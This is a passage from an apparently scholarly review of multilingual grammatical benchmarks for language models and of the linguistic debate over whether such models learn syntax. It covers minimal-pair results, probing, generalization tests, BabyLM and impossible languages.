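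This procedure infers grammaticality from frequency, so it could treat an optional form as an error if writers choose it less than one time in ten. Jumelet and colleagues spot-checked the pairs, but having speakers check all 128,321 would have been too expensive.

### Size, training text and post-training

Little text exists for many of the benchmark's 101 languages. Jumelet and colleagues evaluated 42 models and grouped the languages by how often they appear in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. "Chat" models have had post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers users. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

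| Model | Rarest 60% of languages | Middle 30% | Most common 10% | English | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 77.2 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 99.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 80.3 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 85.8 |

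Models are nearly perfect in English, so their English accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy in other languages. Larger models did better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was significantly more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one in 48 languages and significantly less accurate in none. Post-training lowered accuracy by an estimated 3.3 points, controlling for model size and family.

The amount of text in a language mattered most clearly in a comparison with Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. On the 70 languages they cover, the Goldfish models averaged 93.8%, slightly ahead of Gemma at 93.2% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 92.6%. In 14 languages they were significantly better than every other model. Transfer from English in large models evidently does not make up for scarce text in these languages. Jumelet and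 colleagues could not tell whether the amount of text, its quality or competition between languages was responsible.

Their analysis of individual pairs agrees in part with the English experiments. The models were less certain of the correct verb when the sentence contained attractors, or when they split the correct form into more pieces than the incorrect one. Linear distance between subject and verb had no negative effect once the analysis controlled for attractors and the other factors.

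### Beyond agreement

Agreement errors are easy to generate automatically because changing one word ending is enough, but it is doubtful that agreement can represent the rest of grammar. Taktasheva and colleagues built 45,000 Russian sentence pairs from real text, covering 45 kinds of contrast. The 25 models they tested were sensitive to word endings and agreement but did worse than people on negation, tense and contrasts that depend on structural relations.

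In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested polarity items such as "anymore", which usually need a negation or a similar context. Their 12,866 pairs cover 33 languages. The Turkish rule for these items is strict, unlike the one for plural verbs. "Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı" ("Ahmet didn't do anything") becomes ungrammatical when the verb loses its negative suffix.

Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0% across the languages, with 98.5% in English and 77.7% in Icelandic. For the 28 languages and six models that appear in both benchmarks, accuracy was 89.7% on polarity items and 94.4% on agreement. The difference was negligible for Gemma 3 27B but reached 11.3 points for OLMo 2 32B. Agreement scores therefore approximate accuracy on polarity items for the strongest of these models but overestimate it for the weaker ones.

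The multilingual models' success on the polarity test depends partly on familiar word combinations. A count-based model limited to five-word sequences got 63% of the pairs right. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on those pairs and 87.7% on the rest. Every model became less accurate as the distance between the polarity item and its negation grew.

Poorly constructed pairs are a risk here too. Speakers who checked samples in 17 languages rejected 9.6% of the pairs they judged overall and 30% of those in English, often because the sentence meant to be wrong had an acceptable reading. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed faulty pairs.

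Romanian shows how much the choice of test can affect a comparison between models. MultiBLiMP contains 2,056 Romanian pairs, all on agreement. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs for 50 phenomena, including the marker "pe" that some direct objects require and the double negation of "Nimeni nu a venit", literally "nobody not has come". They later added 5,942 pairs generated with Claude Opus 5.5, keeping only those that human annotators unanimously accepted. The first two models in the table were trained only on Romanian, and the other two are multilingual, with about 9 and 7 billion parameters.

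| Test | RoGPT2 (%) | RoBERT (%) | EuroLLM (%) | Salamandra (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiBLiMP, agreement | 95 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| BLiMP-RO, handwritten pairs | 90 | 92 | 82 | 82 |
| BLiMP-RO, generated pairs | 94 | 95 | 91 | 90 |

Native speakers chose the intended sentence 96% of the time in the handwritten pairs. The multilingual models look as good as the Romanian ones on agreement, but they score 8 to 10 points lower on the handwritten pairs, even though the Romanian model RoGPT2 has only 124 million parameters. Most of that gap disappears on the generated pairs. Sentences written by a language model may use more predictable wording, which would make them easier for other language models, so the handwritten pairs are probably the better guide to what the multilingual models have not learned.

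### Probabilities and prompts in Ukrainian

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 sentence pairs. They scored the pairs in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences and by asking the model which one was correct. They used subject-verb agreement as a control, and the models averaged 95.1% on it when scored by probability.

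The models averaged 15.3% on the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone. Standard Ukrainian requires "Olezhe, zaidy" ("Oleh, come in"), but the models usually gave "Oleh, zaidy" a higher probability. The vocative often has more tokens, but dividing by the number of tokens raised the average only to 32.3%. When other developers continued training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Ukrainian, its accuracy on the vocative rose from 27% to 56% while agreement stayed at 100%, so testing agreement alone would have revealed neither the weakness nor the improvement.

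Many speakers also make some of these errors, which depart from an official standard. The pairs include calques (expressions modelled on Russian), and in the seven pairs that models most often got wrong, the rejected form is common in everyday Ukrainian. Hu and colleagues' argument for minimal pairs depends on errors being rare. When people often write the rejected form, a model can learn the language of its training text accurately and still fail the pair.

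For the direct questions, Babarytskyi and colleagues labelled the sentences in each pair with two letters and asked about the pair twice, swapping the order of the sentences. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, because they almost always named the same letter whichever sentence it stood for. All four models that were consistent in over 60% of pairs had been trained to follow instructions.

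The base version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was consistent in only 19% of pairs but scored 84.6% when prompted, the third-highest result. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute this mainly to its preference for one letter. Their scoring method makes that unlikely, because it averages the model's preference for the correct sentence over the two orders, so a constant preference for one letter would cancel out. For example, if the preference for the correct sentence is +3 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, the model names the first letter both times, but the average is +0.5 and the pair counts as correct. The score therefore suggests that the model distinguishes the sentences, although its answer to a single question would be nearly useless.

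Three of the four consistent models showed no significant difference between the prompting and probability methods, and the fourth did better by probability. A Ukrainian-adapted model that narrowly missed the 60% threshold did better when prompted, scoring 98.6% compared with 88.6% by probability. When prompted, it identified the standard form even in some pairs where it gave the other form a higher probability.

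## Whether success on these tests amounts to knowing grammar

Whether a model like the Ukrainian-adapted one has learned a rule that its probabilities do not always follow depends on what "learned" means. Researchers use the word for at least four things:

- The model reliably prefers grammatical sentences, by whatever means.
- It does so by using an internal structure such as a tree.
- It follows a hierarchical rule in kinds of sentence that its training text lacked.
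- It has the competence of a human speaker, meaning the knowledge of grammar behind what people say and understand.

Evidence that a model meets one standard for knowing grammar doesn't always show that it meets the others. A model might reliably prefer grammatical sentences without representing their syntactic trees. It might also represent the trees but need thousands of times as much text as a child to learn to do so.

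### Reliable preferences

According to the argument from preferences, a system has learned a rule if it reliably prefers sentences that obey the rule to matched sentences that break it. Language models have such preferences, so the argument concludes that they have learned grammar. The first premise is nearly a definition. The second is empirical, and it is true of some rules but not others.

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, tested GPT-2 on sets of closely matched sentences. A sentence that begins "As the doctor studied the book" needs another clause, and in 95.7% of sets GPT-2 gave a full stop after "book" a lower probability than it did without "As". In nested sentences such as "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated", it gave the sensible order of the two verbs a higher probability than the reverse 85.7%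 of the time.

GPT-2 fell short on parasitic gaps, as in "I know what you burned after reading yesterday", where "what" is the object of both "burned" and "reading". Wilcox and colleagues estimate that its training text contains about as much language as a person encounters in eight lifetimes, so people must learn this construction from far less.

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) points to a similar rule, first described in 1967, that if one of two joined clauses has a gap, the other needs one too. English speakers therefore accept "the book that Ann bought and that Bob read" but not "the book that Ann bought and that Bob read the paper". Katzir maintains that every English-speaking child knows this, but the four language models that he, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla tested in 2022 all failed.

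Similar networks can also fail in different ways. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* describes two LSTMs tested on a rule against moving a question word out of a subject. English allows "I know who the family bought the painting by" but not "I know who the painting by fetched a high price". One LSTM accepted both patterns and the other rejected both, although they had similar designs and training text. A result from one network is therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

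A model can also score well because the test is too easy. Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM nearly matched Italian speakers on agreement, but other studies found that LSTMs handle nested clauses badly. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* infers that the Italian sentences probably did not require full human grammatical ability.

### A structure that does the work

A stronger argument looks at how a model reaches its preferences:

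1. A model has learned grammar if it uses a representation of sentence structure to choose between sentences.
2. Probes recover sentence structure from the vectors of language models.
3. Changing that structure changes the models' choices.
4. Language models have therefore learned grammar.

A probe can recover syntactic information that a network doesn't use. In a 2018 study of networks that turn statements into questions, Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained probes to identify the main clause's auxiliary verb and the first auxiliary in the sentence. The probes identified both accurately, whichever one the network relied on. The same year, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues provided better evidence that a model uses the information a probe recovers. Their probe for the subject's number was much less accurate in sentences where the model chose the wrong verb, and they changed the model's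 choices by using the probe to alter its internal state.

The weakest point is the meaning of "structure" in step 3. Successful interventions have mostly changed a word's number or whether it lies inside a relative clause. A patchwork of rules could use that information just as well as a complete grammar. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* concludes from agreement errors that the networks of the time relied on "a complex array of heuristics". A full context-free grammar, which can build phrases inside phrases to any depth, would have let them handle nested clauses correctly.

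In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept that models' internal parses can be wrong, but think that critics set the standard too high. They argue that nobody will find a circuit that implements a grammar exactly, either in a model or in a brain. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", a description that explains behaviour even though no single mechanism corresponds to it. For example, people believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never had the thought, and the belief still helps to predict what they will say.

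On this view, a model can have a grammar without storing one in any particular place. This standard is easier to meet, but researchers can still test whether a model meets it, because a real pattern should let them predict how the model treats sentences unlike those it was trained on.

### A rule that extends to new sentences

Experiments on generalization give a network training examples that fit two rules, then test it on sentences where the rules disagree. The classic case is the English yes-no question. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", which fits either of these rules:

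- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.
- Move the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

The rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main auxiliary produces the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Chomsky assumed that children rarely hear questions that would show which rule is correct. He argued that because they learn the correct rule anyway, they must be born with a preference for rules based on structure. This is the best-known example of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

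In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks on only the ambiguous examples. The reasoning is that, because these examples favour neither rule, a network that then moves the main auxiliary must get that preference from its design. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, at least some designs did prefer the correct rule.

The same study gives three reasons to doubt that these networks had a general bias toward hierarchical rules. First, changing only the random starting weights could change the outcome. Second, some networks may have moved the main auxiliary because their design made counting difficult, and finding the first auxiliary seems to require some counting. Third, the designs that produced the hierarchical rule for questions produced a linear rule when the ambiguous examples were about agreement.

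Networks that combined words in the order given by a parse tree were much more consistent. They tended to follow the hierarchical rule for both questions and agreement, but only when they received correct trees for both the statement and the question.

What a network is trained to predict also affects which rule it learns. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) returned to the same training data, and Futrell and Mahowald report that a more realistic training objective led language models to the hierarchical rule. They compare this to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence, in which a learner can favour a hierarchical grammar because it explains the rest of the language well, even if no single question shows which rule is correct. This would help explain why the objective matters, since a model that predicts whole sentences has to account for more than the questions.

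Word prediction does not always lead to the hierarchical rule, though. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict words in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, and the networks did not learn the rule. Katzir cites the study as another case in which networks fail to learn a basic rule from about as much language as children receive. Ahuja's result still shows that a transformer can learn the hierarchical rule without built-in trees.

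Researchers can also remove a construction from the training text. The phrase "a beautiful five days in Texas" is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) describes an experiment in which models partly learned this construction from training text that contained no instances of it. The models could not have memorized the construction itself, but they may have built it up from similar phrases, and the result is not direct evidence about hierarchy.

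Katzir uses letter patterns to argue that networks generalize unlike people. In "aabbbccddd", the a's match the c's in number and the b's match the d's. In 2023 he showed GPT-4 seven such strings, and it produced new ones that broke the pattern. He blames backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Lan and colleagues instead trained small networks to minimize description length, and these solved some patterns exactly, while networks trained by backpropagation did not. This is good evidence that the training method affects how networks generalize. Katzir's single exchange with GPT-4 adds little evidence, especially about current models.

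### How much explicit trees add

If plain language models lack much syntax, giving them trees should help. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested this by writing the trees into the text as labelled brackets. "Cats chase mice" becomes

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

where S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase. The model learns to predict the brackets along with the words.

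Brackets also make the text longer, which gives the model more computation per word. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary text with one or two meaningless "pause" tokens added after every token. The table shows the percentage of BLiMP pairs that each type of model got right. Where it gives two figures, they come from two versions of the method.

| Model size and training text | Plain text | With pause tokens | With brackets |
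| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million parameters, BBC News | 70.8 | 70.9–72.6 | 81.0–81.5 |
| 500 million parameters, BBC News | 72.3 | 70.9–72.7 | 82.8–83.7 |
| 1 billion parameters, educational web pages | 79.7 | 80.4–80.8 | 81.0–81.8 |

On BBC News, brackets raised accuracy by about 10 points, while pause tokens barely helped. Scattering the same brackets at random lowered the smallest model's score to 67.8%, so their positions mattered. In the largest models, brackets added only 1 to 2 points, and pause tokens gave about half that gain or more.

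The training text changed along with the model size, from about 0.8 billion tokens of distinct news text to about 100 billion tokens of varied web text. Increasing the model size fivefold on the same news text had not changed the gap on BLiMP, which suggests that the additional text closed most of it. On SyntaxGym, a second set of syntactic tests, the increase in model size alone reduced the gap from about 10 points to 3 or less. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

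Trees seem to replace some of the large amount of text that a plain model would otherwise need. The smallest bracket models beat the largest plain model on BLiMP, with a tenth of the parameters and less than 1% as much distinct text. On SyntaxGym, however, they scored 79.5% to 81.4%, while the plain model scored 88.0%. An earlier comparison fits this pattern. When training text was scarce, a network that processed words according to the correct parse kept track of clauses, and an ordinary LSTM did not. But the parse-based network did no better than an LSTM trained on far more text.

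The small gain in the largest models does not prove that plain models already have nearly all the syntax in a tree. A bracket model needs an external parser in both training and testing, so its score also depends on what the parser learned from human annotators. Even correct trees cannot fix every error, because a model may still need to learn, for example, which words require a negation.

### Learning from as much language as a child hears

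Katzir's main argument concerns human-like competence:

1. If language models are even remotely like people, they should draw the same distinctions after the same amount of language.
2. They fail to do so, even with far more language.
3. They are therefore poor theories of human linguistic knowledge.

He calls the requirement in step 1 weak because a model could meet it and still work quite differently from a person. He adds that a future model that learned the missing rules from more text would not affect his argument, which is about what a learner gets from a given amount of text.

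Some linguists have made a stronger claim, that no learner could acquire a grammar from examples alone without innate grammatical knowledge. They often cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that for many classes of languages, no learner is guaranteed to arrive at the right grammar from grammatical examples only. *Language Models as Models of Language* points out that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold for real learning, and that models which learn structure from text plausibly undermine the stronger claim. These models do not show that a child could learn in the same way. The paper estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were trained on ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a child hears.

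The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, is an attempt to close this gap. Competitors train models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. By one estimate children hear at most 10 million words a year, so a child would need at least one year to hear 10 million words and at least ten years to hear 100 million.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best BabyLM entries with related studies. Models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally did not reach human accuracy on the syntactic tests. Replacing ordinary text with child-like language had mixed effects, and presenting simpler sentences first, roughly as children experience them, did not consistently help.

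The comparison is fairer at 100 million words than at 10 million, because the human scores on BLiMP come from adults, and a model trained on 10 million words, one year's worth of language, should not be expected to match them. The training is also less child-like than the word limits suggest. Only about 10% of the text in the second challenge's winning entry was speech to children, and the models in the comparison typically went through their text 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

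Other differences favour children, who see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak. Katzir replies that he knows of no reason why such information would help with a rule about gaps in joined clauses. His reply is plausible for this rule, but less so for finding the subject of a verb, where seeing who is doing what could help.

PoSH-Bench, by Yang and colleagues (2026), is part of newer work that controls the training text more carefully. According to Bazin and colleagues, it compares GPT-2 models trained on 10, 30 or 50 million words, drawn either from Wikipedia or from a collection that is 75% transcribed speech. This design can separate the effects of the amount and kind of language, a task the BabyLM competition mostly leaves to the competitors.

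### "Impossible" languages

Several linguists, including Chomsky, have argued that language models cannot explain human language because they would learn an impossible language just as well. An impossible language breaks a supposed universal of human grammar, such as the principle that rules refer to phrases rather than word positions. In 2020, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks could learn agreement even when the sentences were reversed or randomly shuffled.

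Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged the argument in 2024. They trained GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on a range of altered versions, and compared the models' perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) ÷ N)

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. It was lowest for ordinary English, higher when words were shuffled locally, higher again when whole sentences were shuffled by a fixed rule, and highest when they were shuffled at random.

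The results for random shuffling are the least informative, because random order adds uncertainty that no learner could remove, so even a perfect model would have a higher perplexity. A fixed and reversible rule adds no such uncertainty, since a learner that knew the rule could undo it. The higher perplexity under these rules therefore shows that GPT-2 learns some languages more easily than others.

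The 2024 study doesn't show that GPT-2 prefers hierarchical rules, though. Shuffling also separates words that help to predict each other, which would hurt any learner that relies on nearby words. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the study, name "information locality" as one of the biases that help models learn language.

Bowers and Mitchell have since objected that only two of the altered languages were harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that all of them were harder, and that the study attributed the difficulty to biases that suit language, whether or not those biases are specific to it. They also reject the idea that a useful model must be unable to learn impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

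The reply about Italian is only partly convincing, because people in an experiment can treat an artificial rule as a puzzle, unlike a child learning a first language. But it shows that success on an impossible language doesn't by itself prove that a learner is unlike people.

Katzir makes a related argument from what the world's languages have in common. No known language has a quantifier "gleeb" such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, although the verb "outnumber" can express that meaning. Linguists explain such absences by innate biases, and Katzir sees nothing in language models that would produce these absences. The models do leave them unexplained, which counts against treating the models as complete theories of human language, but not against the claim that they have learned the grammar of English.

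### Competence and performance

Linguists since Chomsky have distinguished competence, which is knowledge of a language, from performance, which is how people use that knowledge under the limits of memory and attention. Many people fail to understand "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" at first because they have trouble applying what they know about nested clauses, but they can often work it out with more time.

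In Katzir's view, language models have no such distinction, so when a model misreads a sentence, "its knowledge is flawed". In one of his examples, GPT-3.5 failed to interpret a nested sentence and did no better when told to think longer. He argues that people often correct their agreement errors on rereading but a model's errors will remain, so similar error rates do not indicate similar knowledge.

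It is doubtful that a model's behaviour directly reflects its knowledge. BERT and the LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues both made some agreement errors even though they still encoded the number information they needed. *Language Models as Models of Language* suggests that competition between circuits is the closest thing models have to a performance error, though this is not quite the distinction linguists draw between competence and performance.

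Extra time and context can help models too. A few examples helped the large model Lampinen tested with nested sentences. Many models released since 2023 write out their reasoning before they answer, so GPT-3.5's failure to improve does not generalize to all models.

*Language Models as Models of Language* warns against "anthropofabulation", the double standard of judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. An example is excusing people's agreement errors as lapses in performance but counting every error by a model as missing knowledge.

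The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if competence differs greatly from performance, we may learn little about competence from a model trained to imitate performance, even if its output is perfect. He accepts that such a model could acquire human-like rules, but thinks it would be surprising.

The size of the gap is disputed. Some theories treat grammar as a collection of patterns that people learn from use, with no hidden system far removed from what they say. Linguists have argued for a large gap partly by claiming that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone. *Language Models as Models of Language* points out that the success of language models weakens this claim, and with it one reason for believing in the gap.

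### The debate among linguists

Piantadosi takes the boldest position in favour of the models in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*. He argues that they are genuine theories of language, with their own representations of syntax and meaning, and that their success undermines nearly every strong claim that language is innate.

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so every learner, even one whose grammar is perfect, needs biases that favour some rules over others. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* argues that a successful network would show that people need not be born with a particular principle, such as Merge, Chomsky's operation for combining phrases. It would not show that the data alone were enough, because the network's design also contributes biases.

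Katzir objects that companies built these models as useful products. He writes that it would be startling if the models also explained human language, much as if a new drone happened to solve a puzzle about how birds fly. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, adds that the goal of science is to explain, "not to approximate surface frequencies". A model can thus predict text extremely well without answering the linguist's questions.

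In their 2025 article, Futrell and Mahowald reject both extremes. They describe language models as highly informative about language but not a complete theory of it, and they expect linguists to keep using concepts such as subjects and filler-gap dependencies. They list Danny Fox and Katzir (2024) and Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) among the researchers who deny that models have learned the key properties of language or ever could.

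In one of the 25 commentaries on the article, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called the models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, while human language rests on an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this confuses what a system learns from with what it can represent. People learn language from sound, but what they learn is not limited to patterns of sound. A grammar can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Their answer refutes the claim that models could not learn a grammar in principle, but experiments are still needed to show whether they have learned one.

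Philip Resnik's objection is harder to dismiss because it holds even if the models are fluent. He sees no reason to expect that aliens who learned to write English by reading everything ever published would have the same mechanisms in their heads as we do. Sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, even where the mechanisms differ. That is a good reason to study language models, but in giving it they concede that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about people.

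Other commentators criticized the reliance on written English and on models that learn without conversation. Futrell and Mahowald mostly agree, but see these as limits of current research that future work can remove.

Commentators also disagree about which linguistic tradition the models support. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, explain language learning by innate formal structure, while usage-based linguists think structure emerges from the statistics of use. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) present the models as a proof of concept for the usage-based view, since nobody built grammatical rules into them.

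In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) argues that language models are compatible with both traditions. Researchers can bias a network towards the structures of a generative theory by first training it on many artificial languages that follow the theory. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2020 with a theory of syllables. Their network then learned the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000. Their network could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with much more data.

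Futrell and Mahowald accept that a network can embody a generative theory. They say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if ordinary language models turned out to have learned its formal structures. But they think the models' success so far favours usage-based linguistics, because the methods behind them came from that tradition.

The origin of the methods is weak evidence about what the trained models contain. McCoy suggests that ordinary models might have acquired a bias towards formal structure from their design, or from the computer code in their training text. The syllable experiment cannot settle whether they did, because it shows only what researchers can put into a network.
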